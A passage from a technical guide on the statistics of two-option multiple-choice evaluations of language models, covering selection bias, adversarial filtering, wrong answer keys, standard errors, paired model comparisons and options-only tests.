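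Suppose a model knows the answers to 500 of 1,000 two-option questions and guesses on the other 500, getting 250 of them right. Then 750 questions pass the filter, and the model's score on them is 100% by construction. If the tester asks those 750 questions again and the model makes new guesses, it should get the 500 it knows and half of the 250 it guessed correctly before, which is 625 out of 750, or about 83%.

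Requiring more correct answers removes more of the guesses:

| Independent correct answers required | Questions kept | Guesses among them | Expected score when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 500 | 75% |
| one | 750 | 250 | 83.3% |
| two | 625 | 125 | 90.0% |
| three | about 563 | about 63 | 94.4% |
| five | about 516 | about 16 | 98.5% |

So even after two correct answers, one "known" question in five is a guess.

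Independence matters here because, if the program always takes the likelier label, sending the same prompt twice gives the same answer (apart from near-ties), and all 250 lucky guesses pass every time. Requiring a correct answer in both orders removes the lucky guesses of a model that defaults to A, but not those of a model that picks the same name in both orders.

*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) screened 3,000 questions with seven probes each, including five option orders drawn at random. For 23% of the questions, two of the five orders were the same, leaving fewer than seven distinct prompts. A two-option question has only two orders, so any further probes have to change the wording.

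### Regression to the mean

The drop from 100% to 83% is an example of regression to the mean. Any test result reflects both ability and luck. Picking the best results also selects for good luck, which doesn't carry over to the next measurement.

Testing only on questions that the model got wrong is misleading too. The model guessed on all 250 of them, so it should get about 125 right if it guesses again. If a developer makes some useless change to the model and then tests it on these 250 questions, accuracy should rise from 0% to about 50%, which looks like a huge success.

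The solution is to choose the questions with one run and compute the score from a separate run. If the program always takes the more likely label, repeating the run doesn't count as a separate one, so the tester needs new wordings or, better, new questions. Using a different model to choose the questions also helps, because the tested model's luck then doesn't affect the selection. The set will still contain too many questions that are easy for both models.

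*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, November 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Schröder trained the small model Qwen3-4B in three rounds to predict what short programs print, and ran the whole procedure four times. The test had 889 programs that the untrained model had failed in all four of its attempts. Under the final grading settings, the untrained model got 12 of them right. After one round of training, the four versions got between 92 and 131 right.

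Schröder then drew a new exam of 2,340 programs without regard to which ones the untrained model got right. The untrained model scored 8.3%, and the average after one round was 8.7%, a difference well within the noise. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points on the programs the untrained model had failed but fell by 37.1 points on the 194 it had got right, or roughly 82 programs gained and 72 lost. The original exam could show the gains but almost none of the losses, because it contained hardly any programs the untrained model could do.

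Average accuracy on the fresh exam rose to 13.8% after the second round of training and 16.7% after the third, so the training did eventually work. Selection mostly inflated the first comparison, which included the model whose failures were used to choose the exam questions.

The luck here came from training rather than from random answers, since the program always took the most probable token. When Schröder retrained the third-round models on the same data with a different random seed, each new version differed from its original on 90 to 144 of the 2,340 programs, while average accuracy barely moved. The same kind of selection could do more damage on a two-option test, where half of all guesses succeed, than on these open questions, where a lucky guess is rare.

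### Adversarial filtering and WinoGrande

Test authors also filter in the opposite direction and remove questions that are easy for a model. This is called adversarial filtering, and the best-known two-option example is WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify what an ambiguous word refers to.

Its predecessor, the Winograd Schema Challenge, had 273 questions written by experts, mostly in pairs called twins. "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large" has a twin that ends in "small", and the changed word flips the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. By 2019, models had reached about 90% on a variant of it. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, suspected that the models were using accidental patterns in the questions. They paid online workers to write 77,000 new questions, and 53,000 of these passed a check by three other workers.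 They then applied an algorithm called AFLite:

1. Train a language model, RoBERTa, on 6,000 of the questions, then discard those questions.
2. Use it to turn each of the other 47,000 questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
3. Train 64 simple linear classifiers to predict the answer from the embedding. Each one trains on a different random 10,000 questions and then predicts the answers to the rest.
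4. Score each question by the share of these predictions that were right.
5. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than 500 score at least 0.75.
6. Go back to step 3 with the remaining questions. Stop when a round removes fewer than 500 or when fewer than 10,000 are left.

In the first round, about 50 of the 64 classifiers make a prediction for each question. If 45 of them are right, the question scores 0.90 and is a candidate for removal.

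The idea is that such a simple classifier can succeed only by using a pattern that many other questions share. In one removed pair, William climbs beginner walls and Jason climbs advanced ones, and the questions ask who was weak and who was strong. A classifier can match "beginner" with "weak" without knowing anything about climbing. AFLite kept a question in which Robert wakes up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, and the model has to work out who had less time to get ready for school.

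AFLite left 12,282 questions. People got 94.0% on the test portion, and the best model, also a RoBERTa, got 79.1%. RoBERTa got 50.0% when its input was only the words next to the blank, so those words no longer revealed the answer.

### Does adversarial filtering make a fair test?

One objection is that the filter penalises the model used to do the filtering. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examined this by running a version of AFLite on four tests, with 18 models as the filter. Filtering with a stronger model made the test harder for nearly every model. On one test where most models had scored 80% to 90%, no model scored above 45% after the strongest filter.

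Nearly every model fell in the rankings when a model with the same base had done the filtering, usually by several places, and none rose. The rest of the ranking also changed from one filter to the next. Some of that is probably noise, as Phang and colleagues point out, because a few questions can reorder models that all score between 35% and 45%. But noise can't explain why a model consistently did worse on tests that its own base had filtered. The 15-point gap between RoBERTa and people on WinoGrande is therefore probably too large, since RoBERTa supplied the embeddings for the filtering.

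The other objection is that bad questions can remain after filtering. Two of the four tests came with labels from five people per question, and Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters kept more of the questions on which these people disagreed. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) gives examples from WinoGrande. One question says that square tablecloths couldn't cover round tables, and then asks which of the two were square. Another can be solved because "nerves" goes with "anxiety" more than with "bipolar", the kind of word association that the test was supposed to exclude.

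The filter had also removed one question from many of the twin pairs. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the questions had no twin, but a recount in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* found 56%. This weakens the test, because a model that relies on the part of the sentence the twins share gets one right and the other wrong, but if only one is in the test, it can get full marks by luck.

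Later work also raises doubts about filtered datasets. *Back to Square One* (2021) says it is unclear how free of accidental patterns a dataset is after AFLite. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to annotate the validation questions of HellaSwag, which also went through adversarial filtering, and found that 85.1% had utterly implausible constructions in their wrong options.

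WinoGrande didn't stay hard for long either. By 2022 the best system had reached 91.2%. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4 with worked examples in the prompt, and 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B. Adversarial filtering was still useful because it removed many easy questions. But a low score on a filtered test is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability being tested, especially if a closely related model did the filtering.

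### Why hard questions often have wrong keys

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong, and a filter that keeps the failures keeps both kinds. Suppose 30 of 1,000 two-option questions have the wrong option in the key, and a model picks the right answer 90% of the time. It is marked wrong on 27 of those 30 and on 97 of the other 970. If the tester keeps only these 124 questions as a hard version of the test, 22% of them have wrong keys, up from 3% in the full set.

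Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives the general formula:

θ = πc/f

Here π is the share of wrong keys in the original test, c is the share of wrongly keyed questions that survive the filter, f is the share of all questions that survive, and θ is the share of wrong keys among the survivors. In the example, θ = 0.03 × 0.90/0.124 = 0.22. With a filter model that gives the true answer to 99% of the questions, θ would be about 0.75, so a more accurate filter model makes the problem much worse.

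Guo measured this on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photos that other researchers had already relabelled by hand. About 11% of the original labels were wrong, but among the 1,892 photos that all 66 image classifiers got wrong, 61% were. However, the classifiers chose from 1,000 possible labels. When Guo applied a filter that allowed only 200 of them, 24% of the surviving labels were wrong, compared with a prediction of 60%. The effect could therefore be smaller on a two-option test than it was with 1,000 labels.

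Language tests have similar problems. In *FinExam-10K* (2026), a set of finance exam questions, 17 models all failed the same 188 questions, and 141 of those lacked some of the context needed to answer them. *WiC is Not WSD* (2026) is closer to the tests discussed here because it uses a two-option task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. People who reviewed samples of a model's "errors" judged the model right in 39 of 120 cases on one version of the task and 76 of 140 on another.

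### What wrong keys do to a score

If 3% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%. For a two-option test, the general relation between true accuracy t, the share of wrong keys e and measured accuracy m is

m = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e

The second term accounts for wrongly keyed questions that the model also gets wrong, which are scored as correct. With e at 3%, a true accuracy of 90% becomes 87.6%, 75% becomes 73.5%, and 50% stays at 50%. Wrong keys therefore lower the scores of the best models the most, and shrink the gap between any two models by 6%. A score of 99% on such a test would be suspicious, since the model would have to match some of the wrong keys, perhaps because it had seen them in training.

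In a test with swapped pairs, an error in the answer key doesn't affect the score on questions the model answers inconsistently, because the model gets one order right and the other wrong whichever option the key marks correct. The errors show up among the questions the model gets wrong in both orders. The invented test has only ten of those, so rereading them would take a few minutes.

Well-known tests such as MMLU have this problem too. One MMLU question asks for a biotic factor, meaning a living part of the environment, that could affect population growth. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* points out that the option marked correct is "Destruction of the ozone layer", although another option is a sudden reduction in animal food. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes errors ranging from keys copied wrongly from the source to questions with missing context. It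 also presents MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 MMLU questions re-annotated by hand, and reports errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed.

In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released a preprint that used agreement between models to look for wrong answer keys in MMLU. They ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these cases. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61.

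MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of the 63 wrong keys, so 29 were new. It had also corrected 51 other keys in the same comparison, each of which at least one model had agreed with. Agreement among all 12 models was a very reliable sign of a wrong key, but it missed 60% of the 85 errors already known. Adding the 29 new errors gives at least 114 wrong keys, or 2.1% of the questions.

This method should be less reliable on a two-option test, because all the models that get a question wrong give the same wrong answer. On a four-option question, twelve models that make unrelated mistakes will rarely all choose the same wrong option.

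Models can make the same mistake even on open-ended questions. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), 27 of 48 runs gave the same wrong value for one physics problem. A tester who set the answer key by a vote among the models would have marked that wrong value as correct.

### Checking and repairing the key

Agreement between models is best used to decide which questions a person should read first. For a set of statistics exams, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found that two of the 25 multiple-choice questions on a high school exam had wrong answer keys. The other questions with very low scores were mostly just difficult, or depended on images or other questions.

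A tester shouldn't drop a question only because a program has flagged it. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) looked for exam questions that appeared more than once with different official answers. Its detector flagged 27 groups, but only two were real conflicts. In 14 groups, the questions referred to different figures that the extracted text didn't include, and another nine groups were flagged because of differences in spacing or punctuation.

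Checking only the questions that models get wrong also biases the result, because each repair can only raise some model's score. Wrong answer keys that match the models' answers stay in the test. To reduce this bias, the checker should also read a random sample of the questions marked right, without knowing which questions were marked right and which were marked wrong.

*From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit 612 medical questions, including 60 that all 12 tested models had solved. Claude didn't see the models' answers. It flagged 125 questions, and removing them raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. The order of the models stayed the same, except that one tie broke. Clinicians haven't yet confirmed the flags, so the size of the rise is provisional.

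If the answer key is wrong but the right answer is clear, the tester should correct the key and keep the question. The tester should drop questions where neither option is correct or both are defensible. Either change has to apply to every model, and the tester should decide on it without looking at which model would benefit.

Bad questions and unreadable replies can also look like gaps in a model's ability. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean evaluation, sorted 5,808 incorrect responses by cause. Defective questions accounted for 342 of them and missing or invalid output for 262, together about one in ten.

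### Making two options out of four

Four-option questions are far more common than two-option ones, so testers often convert them by keeping the correct option and one of the three wrong ones. The new question's difficulty depends mostly on which wrong option they keep.

Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.40 and the wrong ones 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05. It gets the four-option question wrong. Assume that removing options doesn't change the ratios between the others, which is only roughly true at best. The three possible two-option versions then come out like this:

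| Wrong option kept | Probability of the correct option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the one with 0.45 | 0.40/0.85 = 0.47 | wrong |
| the one with 0.10 | 0.40/0.50 = 0.80 | right |
| the one with 0.05 | 0.40/0.45 = 0.89 | right |

If the tester picks the wrong option at random, the model has a two-in-three chance of getting this question right. If the tester always keeps the wrong option that the model rates most likely, its accuracy stays the same as with four options, but the chance level doubles to 50%. The know-or-guess formula would convert a score of 60% to 47% known answers on the four-option test but only 20% on the two-option one. Picking options from a model's own mistakes is another form of adversarial filtering, and it penalises that model in the same way.

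Language models tend to choose the same wrong options. On the 188 questions that all 17 models failed in *FinExam-10K*, typically 81% of the models chose the most popular wrong option, compared with about 60% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On 41 of those questions, all 17 chose the same one. Whether a tester keeps or drops that option could therefore decide the result for every model.

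It is best to pick each question's wrong option by a rule that is fixed in advance and doesn't use the tested models. Random choice is the simplest rule and the easiest to defend. If the test needs to be harder, people who know the subject or a model outside the comparison can pick the most plausible wrong option.

*TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests how models would tutor students with challenging behaviour. In its four-option questions, all four strategies work and the task is to pick the best fit. For the two-option version, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for one strategy that had worked and one that had failed with the same student, similar in scope and detail. It then rewrote both to match in vocabulary, length and tone, and they were assigned to A and B using a random seed. This version tests whether a model can reject a bad strategy, which is a different skill from choosing the best of four good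 ones.

Matching the lengths of the two options is worthwhile. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types* (2025) changed only the length of the options in MMLU, and a small Qwen model's score rose from 60 to 89 with one change and fell from 60 to 36 with another. Larger models may be less sensitive to length, but if the correct option is usually the longer one, any model has an easy clue.

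As before, the tester should run every pair in both orders. *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) converted questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, into pairs and put phrases such as "wait wait" between the options. Accuracy fell, but the wrong option always came second in this experiment, so it's unclear whether the phrases made wrong answers or the second position more attractive.

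Some questions don't work with only two options. "All of the above" makes no sense next to a single other option, and pairing an option with "none of the above" only tests whether the model thinks that one option is right. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) lists phrases that suggest a question depends on its options, including "except", "not true" and "best describes". A "best describes" question may have a different answer, or a much easier one, when only two options are left. The tester should check these questions by hand or leave them out.

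### What to report about exclusions

A report should include enough detail for a reader to reconstruct the full set of questions. For each filter, it should include the rule, when the tester chose it, which model and run the filter used, and how many questions it removed. If the filter removed different questions for different models, the report should include a count for each model and a comparison of the models on the questions the filter kept for every model.

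The report should also give accuracy before and after filtering. Guo similarly recommends reporting accuracy on corrected labels next to the original accuracy. If the tester converted four-option questions, the report should say how they chose which wrong option to keep, and ideally include all four options so that someone else can try a different rule.

For the invented test, the main score stays at 75% on all 200 questions. The tester can add that the model was right on 91.7% of the 120 questions it answered consistently, as long as the same sentence includes the 120.

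## How many questions are needed and how large a difference counts

The invented model scored 75% on 200 questions. On another 200 of the same kind, it might have scored 72% or 78% without being any better or worse. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation, and a tester needs it to judge whether a difference between two scores could be due to chance.

### The standard error of an accuracy

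If a model answers n independent questions once each and gets a share a of them right, the standard error is

SE = √(a(1 − a)/n)

For an accuracy of 75% on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/200) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, in each direction. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. The standard error then describes how far the score is likely to be from the model's accuracy on the whole pool. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls accuracy on the whole pool "generalized accuracy" and accuracy on only the test questions "benchmark accuracy". If the program always takes the likelier label, benchmark accuracy needs no error bar, because rerunning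 the same prompts gives the same score, apart from near-ties. But most people who quote a score also want to know how the model would do on similar questions.

People write the questions rather than drawing them at random, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the formula gives. The standard error also leaves out mistakes in the answer key and how much scores vary between prompt layouts.

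### Why two-option tests need so many questions

Guessing compresses the scores on a two-option test into the range from 50% to 100%. Under the know-or-guess formula, a model that knows 60% of the answers scores 80%, and one that knows 50% scores 75%. If guesses never succeeded, they would score 60% and 50%. If each model gets its own set of questions, telling the two apart takes about 1,090 questions per model on the two-option test, but only about 385 on a test where guesses never succeed.

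Those numbers use two conventional standards. A 5% significance level means that if there is no real difference, the test will report one only 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if the difference is real, the test will detect it 80% of the time. Miller's formula for the number of questions then comes down to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / difference²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. To tell a model with a true accuracy of 55% from a guesser, the difference is 0.05 and the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is about 0.25. That gives 7.84 × 0.25/0.0025, or about 780 questions.

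On a test of that size, a guesser's standard error is 1.8 points, so a score has to reach 53.5% to count as better than guessing. A model with a true accuracy of 55% will reach it about 80% of the time. The number of questions changes quickly with the model's accuracy:

| True accuracy | Independent questions needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 200 |
| 70% | 50 |

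With 200 questions asked once each, the test would detect the 55% model only about 29% of the time. A score near 50% on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the model is guessing.

### The two halves of a swapped pair

The invented test has 400 prompts but fewer than 400 independent questions. Both halves of a swapped pair contain the same people, facts and wrong option, so a question that is easy in one order is often easy in the other.

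Each question should get one score, the average of its two results. That average is 1 for the 110 questions the model gets right in both orders, 0.5 for the 80 it gets right in one, and 0 for the 10 it gets wrong in both. The standard deviation of these 200 averages is 0.297, so the standard error is 0.297/√200, or 2.1 points. The model's score is 75% plus or minus 4.1 points.

If the tester had asked each question once, with the options in random order, the standard error would have been 3.1 points. Asking each question in both orders removes the random variation from option order, which matters a lot for a model whose answer changes with the order on 40% of the questions.

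Putting n = 400 into the simple formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points, which is nearly right here, but only by coincidence. Suppose another model also scores 75% but always chooses the same option in both orders, so it is right twice on 150 questions and wrong twice on 50. The second order then adds no information about the model's accuracy. The standard error is 3.1 points, but the formula with 400 prompts still gives 2.2.

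### Questions that share a passage or a template

The same problem arises when several questions are about one passage. If a model misunderstands the passage, it may get all of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how correlated the scores within each group are. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, three times the simple error, which treats the questions as independent. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was only 10% larger than the simple one.

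A tester can estimate the effect before running anything. If each group has m questions, the standard error grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between groups. Suppose a test has 200 questions, five for each of 40 passages, and ρ is 0.3. The factor is √2.2, or 1.48, so a standard error of 3.1 points becomes 4.5. The test is about as precise as one with 91 independent questions.

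Shared templates can reduce a score's precision much more than shared passages. Changing the names in ten templates could easily produce 200 questions like the one about Lena, Omar and Priya, but a model that can solve one version of a template can probably solve most of the others. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this with a small mathematics model on school problems made from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The simple 95% intervals were about as wide with ten templates as with 100, so with ten they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

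With so few templates, the test contains little information about how much templates differ. Intervals computed by resampling whole templates, a common method for clustered data, still covered the true score only 85% of the time. Qiu got 93% to 98% coverage by estimating ρ from separate questions and widening the simple intervals with the formula above. The 2.1 points for the invented test apply only if its 200 questions are independent. Adding templates would improve that test's precision more than adding names.

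### Intervals for small tests

The 1.96 rule relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed. The rule can fail on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) ran simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which is centred closer to 50% and stays between 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval. Standard software computes both in a line or two of code.

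| Right answers | Usual 95% interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 56% to 94% | 53% to 89% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 150 of 200 | 69% to 81% | 69% to 80% |

When a model gets a perfect score, the usual method gives a margin of error of zero, even after only 20 questions. With 200 questions and a score of 75%, the choice of method hardly matters. Bowyer and colleagues present their paper as an argument against Miller's approach, but the two approaches differ little in practice, since Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions. Their warning applies mostly to specialised tests and to topic scores within a large test.

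The Wilson interval needs one right-or-wrong result per question, so it doesn't fit the half marks that come from swapped pairs. For those, the interval based on question averages is reasonable with a few hundred questions. Accurate intervals are harder to get for small tests with grouped questions. In the simulations, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every size.

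### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose models X and Y each answer the same 500 questions once. Both are right on 300, only X is right on 60, only Y is right on 40, and both are wrong on 100. X scores 72% and Y scores 68%.

If the tester treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions, the standard errors are 2.0 and 2.1 points. The standard error of the difference is √(2.0² + 2.1²), or 2.9 points. Four points divided by 2.9 is about 1.4, well below the 1.96 needed for significance.

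McNemar's test ignores the 400 questions on which the models did equally well, because these can't show which model is better. If X and Y were equally good, each would win about half of the other 100. The test statistic is

z = (60 − 40)/√(60 + 40) = 2.0

This is just above 1.96. The data haven't changed, but the separate calculation counted variation in question difficulty as noise, even though both models answered the same questions.

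Comparing models question by question improves precision more when the models are more alike. If two models each score about 50% and their results differ on 10% of questions, calculating their errors separately overstates the standard error of the difference by a factor of about 2.2. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used a version of McNemar's test to check whether compressing models lowers their accuracy. By pooling several large tests, they could detect drops of only 0.3 percentage points. A real difference that small can still matter less than the choice of separator in the prompt.

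The choice between versions of McNemar's test can matter in a close case. For X and Y, the plain version gives a p-value of 0.046, which is significant at the 5% level, but the exact version and the version with a "continuity correction" both give 0.057, which is not. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios and advised against the exact and corrected versions because they miss too many real differences. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which also gives 0.046 here and never exceeded its 5% error rate in their scenarios. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which compares 19 models on pairs of sentences, still uses the correction. Reporting the difference with its interval, 4 points plus or minus 3.9, is more informative than arguing over which side of 5% the p-value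 falls on.

With swapped pairs, each model scores 0, 0.5 or 1 on every question. The tester can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and divide the standard deviation of these differences by √n to get the standard error of the mean difference.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, that the paired error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. For X and Y, both are 2.0 points. A reader who has only the total scores can therefore be sceptical of any lead smaller than about two standard errors.

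For planning, the variance in Miller's formula is roughly the share of questions that exactly one model answers correctly. If that share is 20%, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 630 questions, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,740. If the share is 10%, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 870.

Comparing ten models in pairs takes 45 comparisons, so about two of the differences would be significant at the 5% level even if all ten models were equally good. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered methods to more than two models, starting with a single test of whether the models differ at all.

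### The best of many prompts

A tester who tries ten prompt formats and reports the best score has ten chances to get a high score by luck. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the best prompt's score with the best score from the same number of random guessers. On a two-option test with 100 questions, the best of ten guessers scores 57.5% on average. The chance of getting 60 or more right is about 3% for one guesser and 25% for the best of ten.

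One study tried 200 sets of worked examples on each of 16 tasks, with six small models. The best result was above the ordinary chance level in 255 of 288 experiments, but 56 of those results were no better than the expected best score among 200 random guessers. This baseline may be a little too strict, because one model's answers under different prompts tend to agree, while the guessers are independent. Luck raises the best score less on a larger test. With 1,000 questions, it takes more than 10,000 guessers for the expected best score to reach 57.5%.

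It is still better to choose the prompt on spare questions. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this is necessary even though the model learns nothing from those questions, because the bias comes from the tester's choice of prompt. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied programs that repeatedly rewrite a prompt and keep the best version. The winning prompt lost part of its apparent advantage on separate questions, about as much as sampling noise would predict.

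### What accuracy hides

Suppose a model's log odds for the right answer rise from −2 to −0.1. The probability of the right answer goes from 12% to 47.5%, but the wrong option is still more likely, so the question is still scored as wrong. If the log odds then rise by another 0.2, the question is scored as right.

Two common scores use the probabilities directly. Let p be the probability of the right answer, rescaled so that the two labels' probabilities add up to 1. The Brier score is (1 − p)², and the log score is −ln p. Lower is better for both.

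| Log odds for the right answer | p | Accuracy | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.78 | 2.13 |
| −0.1 | 0.475 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

The log score has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes or wrong answer keys can dominate the average. The Brier score is at most 1, or 2 in papers that add up the squared errors of both options. A position preference affects both scores, so the tester should average each one over the two orders of the options.

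Miller suggests the simpler alternative of using p itself as the score. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, this cuts the variance from 1/4 to 1/12, so a third as many questions give the same precision. But the average of p is the expected accuracy when answers are sampled, so it isn't comparable with a score from taking the more likely label.

Developers care about small improvements because they want to predict how a larger model will do before paying to train it. To find out why accuracy is hard to predict, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*) measured how closely each question's score followed the amount of computation used in training, using five families of models and 12 multiple-choice tests.

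On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the right answer among everything the model could have written had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. When the probabilities were rescaled to cover only the listed options, that share fell to about 40%. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

Most of the loss comes from the wrong options. If the right answer has a probability of 0.30, the model is scored as correct when the wrong answer has 0.20 and as incorrect when it has 0.40. Larger models tend to give more probability to both answers, and the amount on the wrong one varies greatly between questions. A developer therefore has to predict both probabilities to predict accuracy. The Brier score doesn't solve this because it also uses the rescaled probabilities.

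The raw probability of the right answer is therefore worth saving along with p. With lettered options, though, the raw probability also rises when a model becomes more likely to reply with a letter, so the tester should check the label mass before concluding that the model knows more.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used small models to predict which training data would work best for larger ones. Their predictions were more reliable when they scored models by the probability assigned to the text instead of by accuracy. However, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data on predicting task performance from a model's average prediction error in training, and found a close fit to a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases.

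## Checking that the answer depends on the question

A model can score well above 50% on a two-option test without seeing the questions, if the correct options differ from the wrong ones in some way it can pick up on. Error bars don't reveal this, and neither does swapping the order of the options, because the differences between them stay the same. To detect it, the tester has to remove the question, change it, or take away the options.

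### How the options can reveal the answer

The simplest clue is length. In HaluEval QA, which tests whether a model can tell accurate answers from false ones, the false answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of the answer text, including length, negation and hedging. On HaluEval QA, the area under its ROC curve was 0.973, so it would rank a random accurate answer above a random false one about 97% of the time.

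Tone can be a clue even when the answers are similar in length. The two-option version of TruthfulQA, described in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, uses wrong answers picked by hand and matched to the correct ones in format and length where possible. The six features still identified the correct answer 68.9% of the time, mostly because of negation. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is partly unavoidable, because the questions are about common misconceptions and "No" is often the right reply. Other tests have almost no clues of this type. On PIQA, for example, the area was 0.509, barely above chance.

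Wrong answers can also be recognizable without the question because of how they were written. In HellaSwag, people wrote the correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without the question, and it got 87% on HellaSwag, where chance is 25%. It got 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset meant to fix HellaSwag's problems, and 83% on two-option TruthfulQA. In an MMLU-Pro question that asks for a change in entropy, nine of the ten options end in "J/K" and the correct one is a plain "0".

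Finally, an option can be implausible whatever the question is. A model that has learned what spiders eat can reject "Spiders eat grass" without using the question. This takes real knowledge, but not necessarily the knowledge that the question was supposed to test.

### Running an options-only test

In an options-only test, the model sees the two options but not the question. For the example about ages, the facts have to go too:

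```
A. Omar
B. Priya
Answer:
```

The procedure is otherwise close to the main run:

1. Delete the question and any passage or facts from every prompt, and keep the labels and layout.
2. If the model needs an instruction, tell it that the question is missing and that it should pick the option most likely to be correct.
3. If the prompt has worked examples, delete their questions as well, and keep the correct labels balanced.
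4. Run both orders of the options and read the answer token in the same way as before.
5. Save the answer and the label probabilities for every prompt, since the total score isn't enough for the comparison below.

When each question is scored with its options in both orders, a score above 50% can't come from a label or position preference alone. In a yes/no test without a passage, removing the question leaves only "yes or no". If there is a passage, the tester can remove it and keep the question to check whether the question's wording alone predicts the answer.

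A low score on the options alone doesn't prove that they contain no clues, because a model may be able to detect clues that it doesn't use when prompted. When Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B only the options from MMLU-Pro, it scored 23% with prompting and 41% after training on them. But training teaches a model clues that it might never have used in an ordinary test. Prompting is therefore better for judging one model's score, and training is better for judging the questions.

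### What models do without the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) published the first careful study of this in prompted language models, *Artifacts or Abduction*. They gave four open models, including Llama 2 70B and Mixtral, the options without the questions from three four-option tests (ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag). Each prompt had 5 to 25 worked examples, also without questions. The baseline was to always pick the most common correct label.

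The models beat this baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. Llama 2 had the largest lead, 33 points on HellaSwag, where it got 58.5%. Balepur and colleagues then tested three explanations:

- **Memory.** They kept the question but left the options blank, or gave all four the text of the correct one. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and accuracy was barely above the baseline in one case and no better than it in the rest.
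- **Clues in single options.** They had the models judge each option alone as true or false. On ARC and MMLU this did worse than showing all the options together, so the models were probably also comparing the options with each other.
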